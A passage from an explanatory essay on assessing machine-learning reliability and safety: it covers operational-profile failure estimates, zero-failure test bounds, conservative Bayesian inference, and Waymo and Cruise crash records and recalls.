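| The data are a fair sample of real use | Yes, against records from operation; before release, only by comparison with similar products |
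| All inputs in a small cell have the same true label | Partly, by having people label several inputs in a sample of cells |
| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | Only in the cells that people label; for the rest it is an argument |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Partly, with repeated recordings of the same scene; usually it is an argument |
| The errors in the estimates of Op_i and λ_i are independent | Not directly, but analysts can repeat the whole calculation on resampled data and see how much λ varies |
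| For images, the choice of which cells to test is the main source of uncertainty | Yes, by calculating the neglected variances for some of the cells |

The assumption that the data are a fair sample of real use is often false, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples for every category so that the classifier does well on all of them. If the carmaker trained its sign reader on equal numbers of clear and foggy photographs and estimated the profile from them, the method would again return 5.05 per cent. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data using expert advice or records from earlier products, or estimating the profile while the system runs and watching for sudden changes.

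The assumption that the classifier beats random guessing everywhere is more worrying, because part of the purpose of a safety case is to find the places where the classifier does not. Dong and colleagues call these "really bad failure regions" and say that finding them would take a new mechanism or more human labelling. An assessor with a limited labelling budget would probably do best to spend it on empty cells that are common in real use.

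The estimate of the minimum distance between classes is also fragile. The closest pair in a sample can never be closer than the closest pair in reality, so the estimate tends to be too high. In the Siemens problem, the cells are only 0.3 per cent narrower than the smallest distance in the data, so a single new point could show that they are too wide.

Dong and colleagues admit that independence is "hard to justify in practice" and assume it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. The assumption is clearly false for their profile estimate, because one broad bump contributes to thousands of cells. If one cell's probability is too high, its neighbours' are probably too high as well. These correlated errors do not cancel, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published standard deviation.

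Assuming an even spread within a cell seems reasonable for random camera noise, but less so for lighting, which follows the time of day. The conservative estimate in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* avoids this assumption by learning an unfavourable distribution of disturbances from the data. In tests on three image collections, it gave lower robustness figures than the usual choices of distribution.

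For systems like the Siemens classifier, an assessor can estimate the failure probability more simply by drawing a random sample of inputs from real use, having people label them and counting the errors. This requires a fair sample, correct labels and independent inputs, but no cells, votes or minimum distances, although in 2022 Dong and colleagues doubted that any equally rigorous method could manage with weaker assumptions than theirs. When failures are rare, sampling needs a large number of labelled inputs, which is why assessors bring in robustness evidence.

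### Compromises for images

The space of possible photographs is too large to divide into small cells. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, and just halving the range of each would produce 2^196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore make two compromises.

They estimate the profile by applying kernel density estimation to compressed images. A variational autoencoder, a network trained to squeeze an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them, reduces each image to 8 or 16 numbers. Each compressed image becomes the centre of one region, which contains the rebuilt image and all its slightly disturbed versions. These regions do not cover the whole space, and they test only a random selection of them. The estimate of λ is the average failure rate of the selected regions, weighted by the estimated profile.

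If the images are a fair sample of real use, this weighting counts the profile twice, because common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample and the weights favour them again. For example, suppose clear weather and fog are two equally large regions of the compressed space. A random sample of the sign reader's images would be 98 per cent clear, and a plain average of their failure rates would give the right answer, 0.298 per cent. Weighting each clear image by 0.98 and each foggy one by 0.02 lowers the estimate to 0.104 per cent, because the foggy images then contribute almost nothing.

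Another problem is that the size of the regions can change the estimated probability of failure in real use, which should not depend on a setting of the test. In the Siemens problem, the cells fill the square, so their width affects only how finely the method divides it. With images, the width determines how much noise the classifier has to withstand. Dong and colleagues choose it from the distance between classes, which is unrelated to how noisy the cameras are. They also applied the method to CORONET, a tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer, and found that its estimated reliability fell as they widened the regions. To avoid this problem, the carmaker would have to measure the noise of its own cameras and test with that amount of noise.

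The results for two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, show how far the estimates can stray from ordinary test errors:

| Classifier | Error on test images | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

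The high estimate for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is plausible, given how much noise the test adds. Zhang and colleagues measured a failure rate of 38 per cent for a different network under noise of the same size. The MNIST estimates are hard to believe, because the ordinary classifier gets 0.51 per cent of its own training images wrong, and adding noise should not reduce its errors to a tenth of that. Double weighting could partly explain the low estimates, as could the autoencoder, which tends to smooth away the oddities that make a digit hard to read. Training images probably lower the estimates further, since the MNIST calculation uses 70,000 regions, the size of the whole collection, and six in seven images in the collection are training images.

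On CORONET, the method's estimate matched the result of drawing 100,000 random samples, and the method found rare failures more easily when the disturbances were tiny. This supports the sampling part of the method. It is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because a mistake in the labels would affect both calculations if both used the same labels.

### A more robust detector that finds fewer signs

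Dong and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot, the small Jackal, which had to detect five kinds of traffic sign. They trained one version of its detector normally and another with adversarial training, then compared the two by average precision. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the signs with fewer false alarms.

Adversarial training cut the mean over the five signs from 0.98 to about 0.81 according to their summary, or from 0.988 to 0.801 on the test images alone. They warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the detector less reliable. In their simulated underwater vehicle, whose hazards they also analysed, the mean fell only from 0.917 to 0.854, and adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability.

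A rough equation for the trade-off is reliability = generalisability × robustness, where generalisability is the ability to handle new inputs and robustness is measured around those inputs. If we use average precision as an approximate measure of generalisability, the ground vehicle's detector kept 81 per cent of its generalisability after adversarial training. Robustness is a proportion, so it cannot exceed 1. Adversarial training could therefore have improved reliability only if the ordinary detector's robustness was below 0.81.

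The mean of 0.801 also gives each kind of sign equal weight. The score for cross signs hardly changed (0.989 to 0.985), but the score for one-way signs fell from 0.990 to 0.520. In a town centre where half the signs were one-way and the rest were split equally among the other kinds, the weighted mean would be about 0.70. Whether adversarial training makes the robot more or less reliable depends on where it will drive and how much noise its camera produces.

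### Newer methods use coarser groups

Researchers have kept the weighted sum but mostly given up the tiny cells. In Zhao's 2026 version, the profile covers demands, which are tasks at whatever level of detail suits the claim, such as reading a stop sign in thick fog. Each demand can reach the system in many forms. For the stop sign, these could be photographs from different angles and with different amounts of camera noise. A second distribution describes how often each form occurs, and robustness is the probability that the system gets the demand right across those forms. The failure probability is then

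λ = Σ (probability of the demand) × (1 − robustness on that demand)

This uses the proportional scores from robustness testing directly, but it works only if the forms occur in the test as often as they do in reality and leave the task unchanged. Zhao stresses that a small numerical distance between two inputs does not guarantee that the task is unchanged. He also warns against counting the same variation twice. If the carmaker's photographs already contain ordinary camera noise, adding more would make the sign reader look worse than it is. Zhao presents the method as a research programme, and nobody has yet validated the whole of it against failures in operation.

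In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) replace the cells with types of task. They tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of reading questions, and it answered about 91 per cent of one set and 55 per cent of the other correctly. If the harder set makes up a tenth of real use, the weighted success rate is about 87 per cent. If it makes up nine-tenths, the rate is about 59 per cent. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 per cent on the same sets, so the same change in use would lower its weighted rate only from about 89 to 85 per cent. It is easier to make a claim about a system that performs evenly across tasks, because an error in the profile changes its weighted rate less. These profiles were illustrations, not measurements of how people use the models.

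A company that keeps records of use can calculate how uncertain its profile is. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, express this uncertainty as a range. If m of the M inputs in a log belong to a category, the estimate of its share runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight the analyst gives to beliefs held before seeing the log. Suppose the carmaker has a log of 50 signs, one of them in fog, and sets s at 2. The estimated share of signs in fog then runs from 1.9 to 5.8 per cent, and the sign reader's estimated failure rate from 0.29 to 0.67 per cent. With 1,000 signs in the log, 20 of them in fog, the estimated failure rate runs from 0.30 to 0.32 per cent. The range covers the choice of prior beliefs but not sampling error, so the real uncertainty is wider.

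Some recent work does not produce a failure probability. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) also divides real use into scenarios, but it measures how far an input must change before a model fails and averages that distance over the data. To turn the distance into a failure rate, an engineer would still need to know how often changes of that size occur. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) starts from the safety case and extends an established procedure for building safety arguments, because the procedure did not deal adequately with changes in the operating environment such as frost or dimmer light.

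Many tests on a few inputs can make any of these estimates look more certain than it is. Tunctürk and colleagues tested three language models that read chemical hazard warnings from the web pages of the European Chemicals Agency. They made 270 calls but used only nine substances, and all seven failures of one model came from a single substance. When they treated every call as a separate case, their estimates for the best model's failure probability ranged from 0.05 to 3.6 per cent. When they counted each substance once, the range widened to 0.4 to 33.5 per cent. The carmaker would face the same problem if it tested 1,000 noisy copies of one photograph, because it would learn almost nothing about the other signs on the road.

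## How much operating evidence does a reliability claim need?

Suppose the carmaker avoids that mistake with a new version of its sign reader. Its engineers draw 10,000 different signs at random from real roads, people label them, and the program reads every one correctly. The failure rate is evidently low, but not necessarily zero. A program that misreads one sign in 20,000 would pass the same test more often than not.

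How high could the rate still be? If p is the failure probability per use, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent uses is (1 − p)^n. The engineers look for the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5 per cent fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails on fewer than 0.03 per cent of signs. If the carmaker's cars read a million signs a day, the program could still misread up to 300 of them.

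The 95 per cent describes the test, not the program. A program with a failure rate above 0.03 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. To say how likely this program is to be good enough, the engineers would also need to estimate how likely that was before the test.

Good programs can easily fail such a test. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 signs without an error, a program can misread no more than about one sign in 95,000, an error rate 28 times lower than the test can establish. The data are still useful after a failure, but the bound rises from 3.0/n to 4.7/n, and a second failure raises it to 6.3/n. The pharmacy with two wrong dose limits in 20,000 logged questions could therefore claim an error rate below about 0.03 per cent, three times the rate it observed. Engineers who fix a fault and run the same 10,000 signs again cannot count them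 as new tests.

The formula depends on four conditions. First, the uses must be independent. If 10,000 photographs come from only 100 streets, they could be worth little more than 100 tests, which would give a bound of 3 per cent. Second, the test must follow the operational profile. Third, the software must not change, because the formula assumes a single failure probability, p. Fourth, somebody must notice the failures. If the people who check the answers catch only half of the errors, a run with no observed failures supports a bound of 0.06 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

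### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as one trial, a fleet must drive

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

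That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Testing for injuries takes far less driving because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate, before the cars went on sale, that they were safe in terms of deaths.

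Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, set a higher target in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that the public would expect machines to cause a thousand times fewer deaths than human drivers, and put the distance needed to show this at 30 billion miles. A car at exactly the target rate would cause one death on average over that distance, but would have a 37 per cent chance of causing none, so 95 per cent confidence would require about 90 billion miles without a death. They also objected that a developer could accumulate easy miles on empty roads, and that changing one line of the car's planning software would reset the count to zero.

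### Rates that no test can reach

Aviation has had this problem for longer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for one failure.

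The requirement is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

One way engineers have tried to avoid the waiting time is to fix each fault as it appears, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program and found that they would have to remove 23 faults before the curve reached the required rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures appear first. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose by a factor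 of 3.6 while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which the curve would not reflect until the next failure.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, their small failure probabilities would multiply into a tiny one. Experiments found some improvement, but much less than independence would give, partly because inputs difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the others.

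A developer's track record gives only limited support to a reliability claim. If all n of a developer's previous projects met the requirement and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is 86 per cent.

Takeovers of a car's software by a human supervisor are more frequent events, but counting them is an unreliable way to measure safety. Supervisors sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong, and sometimes miss a danger that the car escapes by luck. As the software improves, they may also trust it too much to intervene when they should, so takeovers could become rarer without the car becoming safer.

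In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier work and find that its main conclusion still holds, although cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. The doubt then shifts from the number of tests to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the automatic check on each answer is correct. They also reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system. A nuclear protection system, for example, can in principle be a few lines of code. Some practitioners they respect consider it a delusion to put probabilities on design faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which practices make software safe are already disagreeing about how often it will fail.

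Their 1993 paper also gives a simple rule. If an observer knows only that a system has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again without failing. An observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must therefore be almost convinced that the system is that reliable before the test begins.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

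Bayesian statistics lets an assessor include what they believed before the test. The assessor states a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. This works well when there are many results, but with few or no failures, the shape of the prior largely determines the answer, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs they can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system's reliability. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu et al., 2019) adapts the method to cars, where a few failures are likely. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) extends it to new software and new cities.

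Their assessor supplies three numbers. The engineering goal, ε, is the death rate the designers aimed for, here one hundredth of the human rate. The prior confidence, θ, is the probability, before any road test, that the car meets that goal. The third number is a floor, the lowest death rate any car could have given that tyres and engines sometimes fail. They set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

If nobody has died, the least favourable prior is easy to describe. Every good car only just meets the goal, and every bad car is only just worse than the rate to be ruled out, which makes good and bad as hard to tell apart as possible. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than p is then at least

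θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95 per cent and p to the human rate gives the necessary mileage. Zhao and colleagues worked out the cases of 10 and 90 per cent, and the others follow from the same formula:

| Confidence before road tests that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
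| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who thinks the car has an even chance of meeting the goal needs almost exactly RAND's mileage. One who is already 95 per cent sure needs no road test, because the prior alone meets the standard. The method shows how much of the final confidence comes from road testing and how much from the prior, but it doesn't make weak evidence stronger. However many miles the car drives, the assessor can never claim a death rate lower than the goal, because nothing in the prior supports one.

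A convenient prior can hide how much the required mileage depends on assumptions. The assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the car meets the goal has not specified how dangerous it would be if it didn't. Suppose a colleague assumes that it would then be ten times as deadly as human drivers. Fatal crashes would soon expose such a car, so 7 million miles would be enough instead of 69 million. This reduction comes entirely from the assumption, not from new evidence about the car.

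Standard "neutral" priors have the same weakness, especially after a failure. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a car with one death on its record must drive to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate. The distance is 0.95 billion miles under one textbook prior and 1.15 billion under another, but 3.88 billion under the conservative method with 90 per cent prior confidence.

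That last figure depends heavily on the floor, and few assessors could say which floor is right. When there has been a death, good cars are almost perfect under the least favourable prior, so the death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one. If the assessor raises the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹², which is still about 10,000 times better than human drivers, the requirement falls to about 2.2 billion miles.

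### Where the prior confidence comes from

For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence mainly on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These systems need no machine learning, so engineers can check them with conventional methods. The assessor would then ask what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to have no dangerous faults. Zhao and colleagues admit that engineers still have to work out how to justify prior confidence as strong as cars require.

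*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to neural networks. Verifying that a network's answers remain stable near given inputs provides part of the evidence for an initial claim, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below one in 10,000. Failure-free operation then raises that confidence. The assessor can also start from other partial claims, such as a limit on the average failure probability or a stated chance of completing the next thousand uses without failure. A claim that the network might be perfect is harder to defend for images, because people sometimes disagree about the correct label.

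This is a better use of robustness evidence than treating it as the failure probability itself, but errors in the evidence still matter. For the Siemens problem, the 97.5 per cent upper bound was 0.0049, but the error on test points was almost four times as high. An assessor who took the bound at face value would start with more than 95 per cent confidence in it and conclude that no operational testing was necessary.

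### Waymo's record

RAND's mileage no longer looks out of reach. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It publishes the differences, from which the approximate counts follow:

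| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 55 fewer (95%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 841 fewer (82%) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 357 fewer (82%) |

Three crashes is a small count, and chance could have made it somewhat higher or lower. The usual 95 per cent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction in serious-injury crashes is probably between 85 and 99 per cent, if the human figure is right. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities and Waymo only millions. As Waymo correctly points out, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller record, and a larger human one would barely reduce it.

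The evidence is thinner for single cities. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-seven chance of having none over that distance. The zero-failure bound for Atlanta is 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, zero crashes over 67 million miles is strong evidence, because the bound is 0.045 against a human rate of 0.15.

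Waymo chose how to estimate the human figures, and it made two adjustments that are reasonable but make its cars look better. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. For the any-injury comparison, it also raises the human count to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

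### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers in a July 2026 preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers removed minor crashes from Waymo's count instead of adding unreported ones to the human count. Companies have had to report even scrapes to the federal government, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22 per cent of them. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent (interval 60 to 75 per cent).

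| Crashes per million miles | All police-reportable, Waymo v human | Difference | With injury, Waymo v human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 v 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 v 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 v 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 v 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 v 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 v 1.73 | −77% |
| Austin | 3.60 v 3.48 | +3% | 0 v 1.42 | −100% |

The Austin figures mean very little, because they come from two crashes in little more than half a million miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that Waymo's smaller crash reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police, and the injury figures support this. Human drivers in San Francisco and Phoenix have injury crashes at almost the same rate, but San Francisco records only half as many crashes overall, so many minor ones there probably go unrecorded. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reports, $300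 against $1,000 in California, would also widen the gap in recorded crashes. For injury crashes, Waymo's advantage is similar in both cities, although these rates are based on only 14 Waymo crashes across all four cities.

The two comparisons use very different human rates. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 per million miles, five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use for the wider urban area. Waymo's rate is still lower if we combine the least favourable figures from each source. Its count of all alleged injuries gives 0.67 crashes per million miles across its cities, 55 per cent below the unadjusted human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS study. The periods and definitions don't match, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the advantage on injuries is real and that its size depends a good deal on the benchmark.

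Critics also object that driverless cars often travel with nobody inside to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, and 81 per cent of the crashes of empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent for occupied ones. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag deploys, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. That is a good reply, but it doesn't establish how much of the injury reduction comes from cars being empty.

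The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is a modest achievement for a machine that is never drunk or distracted. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo partly agrees, saying that its crash record measures the effect on today's roads and that the claim to be safe enough rests on a safety case completed before release. An overall rate can also hide poor behaviour in one situation, such as passing a stopped school bus. Both comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate the same rates for them.

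### Deaths

The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo includes them in its serious-injury category but doesn't report them separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in their data had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

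At the same human rate, we would expect about six in 271 million miles. A published count would now be informative, though not precise, and Waymo says it plans to release one. Passing RAND's 275 million miles will not be enough by itself, because that figure applies only to a record without deaths and uses a national rate that covers freeways as well as city streets.

Waymo also offers indirect evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers get into, and the software may cause other kinds of fatal crashes.

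### New software and new cities

Waymo's totals combine every software release since its driverless service began, so they reflect the average safety of past versions. If the latest release had driven 10 million miles and was as dangerous as the average human driver, it would have caused about two serious-injury crashes. If that raised Waymo's total from three to five, the reported reduction in such crashes would fall only from 95 to 91 per cent, a change few people would notice.

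Waymo points out that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling is sensible for estimating a technology's effect, but a safety case for the next release needs evidence about that release. Even a long trend of improvement doesn't guarantee that the next release will be safe, since a single update can reduce safety.

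Engineers can use the zero-failure bound again to judge a release on its own record. To support a claim that it does no worse than the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the release would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this could take only weeks, but the public would be exposed to the risk in the meantime.

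The same difficulty arises in new cities. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo hasn't operated. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Mobileye's engineers would restart the mile count after each software change, while pooling keeps all the old miles. Zhao and colleagues propose an approach between the two, in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version or city is no more dangerous than the old one. The car that needed 69 million miles without a death needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. It needs another 19 million if they are 99 per cent sure, and about 170 million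 if they are 80 per cent sure.

The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor's 90 per cent confidence in the design goal applied only to the old version. For the new version, the assessor has only the comparison to rely on, and even a small doubt about it greatly increases the operating evidence needed. Robustness tests may be most useful here, since they are more dependable for comparing two versions than for predicting the failure rate of either. But the comparison has to cover the situations that lead to crashes, and a better score on blurred photographs would not be enough to justify 99 per cent confidence.

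## Why can a reliable system still be unsafe?

Suppose the carmaker tests two sign readers on 10,000 signs each. The first misreads 30, all parking signs, and the second misreads 5, all stop signs. The second is six times as reliable, yet most people would rather ride with the first. A failure rate doesn't reflect how dangerous each mistake is, and many mistakes hurt nobody. Dong and colleagues therefore want a safety claim to count only the misclassifications that matter for safety.

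Harm can also occur when nothing has failed. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that contains machine learning, gives three ways this happens. Parts that each work as specified can interact in a way nobody anticipated, the designers can make a wrong assumption, or people can use the system outside the conditions it was built for.

The chapter *Safety* uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to show that making a system more reliable can make it less safe. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure inside may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure prevents the build-up, so a tank with a valve and thinner, less reliable walls can be safer.

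Leveson's tank still has to burst before anyone gets hurt. Two cases involving driverless taxis come closer to harm without failure.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise waited at a red light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a woman who was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at about 19. The Cruise car stopped with her underneath it. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department said that this second movement increased the risk of further injury,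 and may have caused such injury.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultants Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car pulled over because its designers had programmed it to move out of traffic after a less serious collision. They had specified an emergency stop for a frontal collision.

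The car's software chose the wrong response because it registered a side impact. It located impacts using the tracking data from the moment before. At that moment, the woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane.

Not every part of the system worked. The car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and an error in its map also contributed to its decision to move. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points to "functional insufficiencies", which are weaknesses in what a system can do rather than defects in how engineers built it. The car's software had calculated paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the two might hit each other. It lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. If the car had braked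 as soon as she landed in its lane, it would not have touched her.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also describes an earlier moment that an accuracy test would have scored as a success. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car more than doubled its speed because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect them.

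Cruise described the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) gives no dates for most of these collisions, so the two counts may not conflict.

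Neither count could have revealed the hazard that the car might drive on with a person underneath it. A crash record shows one crash and one injured pedestrian whether the car stays put or drives on. The hazard also arises only after a collision with a pedestrian, and Cruise had very few of those, so its five million miles of driving provided almost no evidence about what the car would do after one. Even if a fleet handled five such collisions correctly, the zero-failure bound would still allow a failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

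Remote staff could not have prevented the second movement. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. When one of the wheels began to slip, software that monitors the car's own motion stopped the car, although nobody had designed the software for this purpose. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and told NHTSA that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

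### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping or slowing down for such buses and then driving past them. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and as a result it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car moved off.

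Stopping for school buses and not blocking them are both sensible requirements, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before the new release. The hazard arose from the combination, so this is a better example of parts interacting unexpectedly than the Cruise crash.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to its cars illegally passing school buses, and no collisions. It updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. In the statement announcing the recall, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's chief safety officer also said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The recall is consistent with that record, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to a crash count. Waymo's overall crash record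 therefore could not have revealed this hazard.

The absence of collisions was weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases by the time of the recall. If 19 cases without a collision were the only evidence, the chance of a collision in each case could be as high as 15 per cent. The true figure is probably much lower, because the cars could still detect children and brake for them, but that estimate relies on the cars' design rather than their record. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of the Austin cases the car moved off while a student was crossing the street.

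The software update did not end the problem. Five of the 19 cases came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for theirs. Then, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This time the person meant to help the software made the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a comparison with human drivers might have made the car's behaviour look normal.

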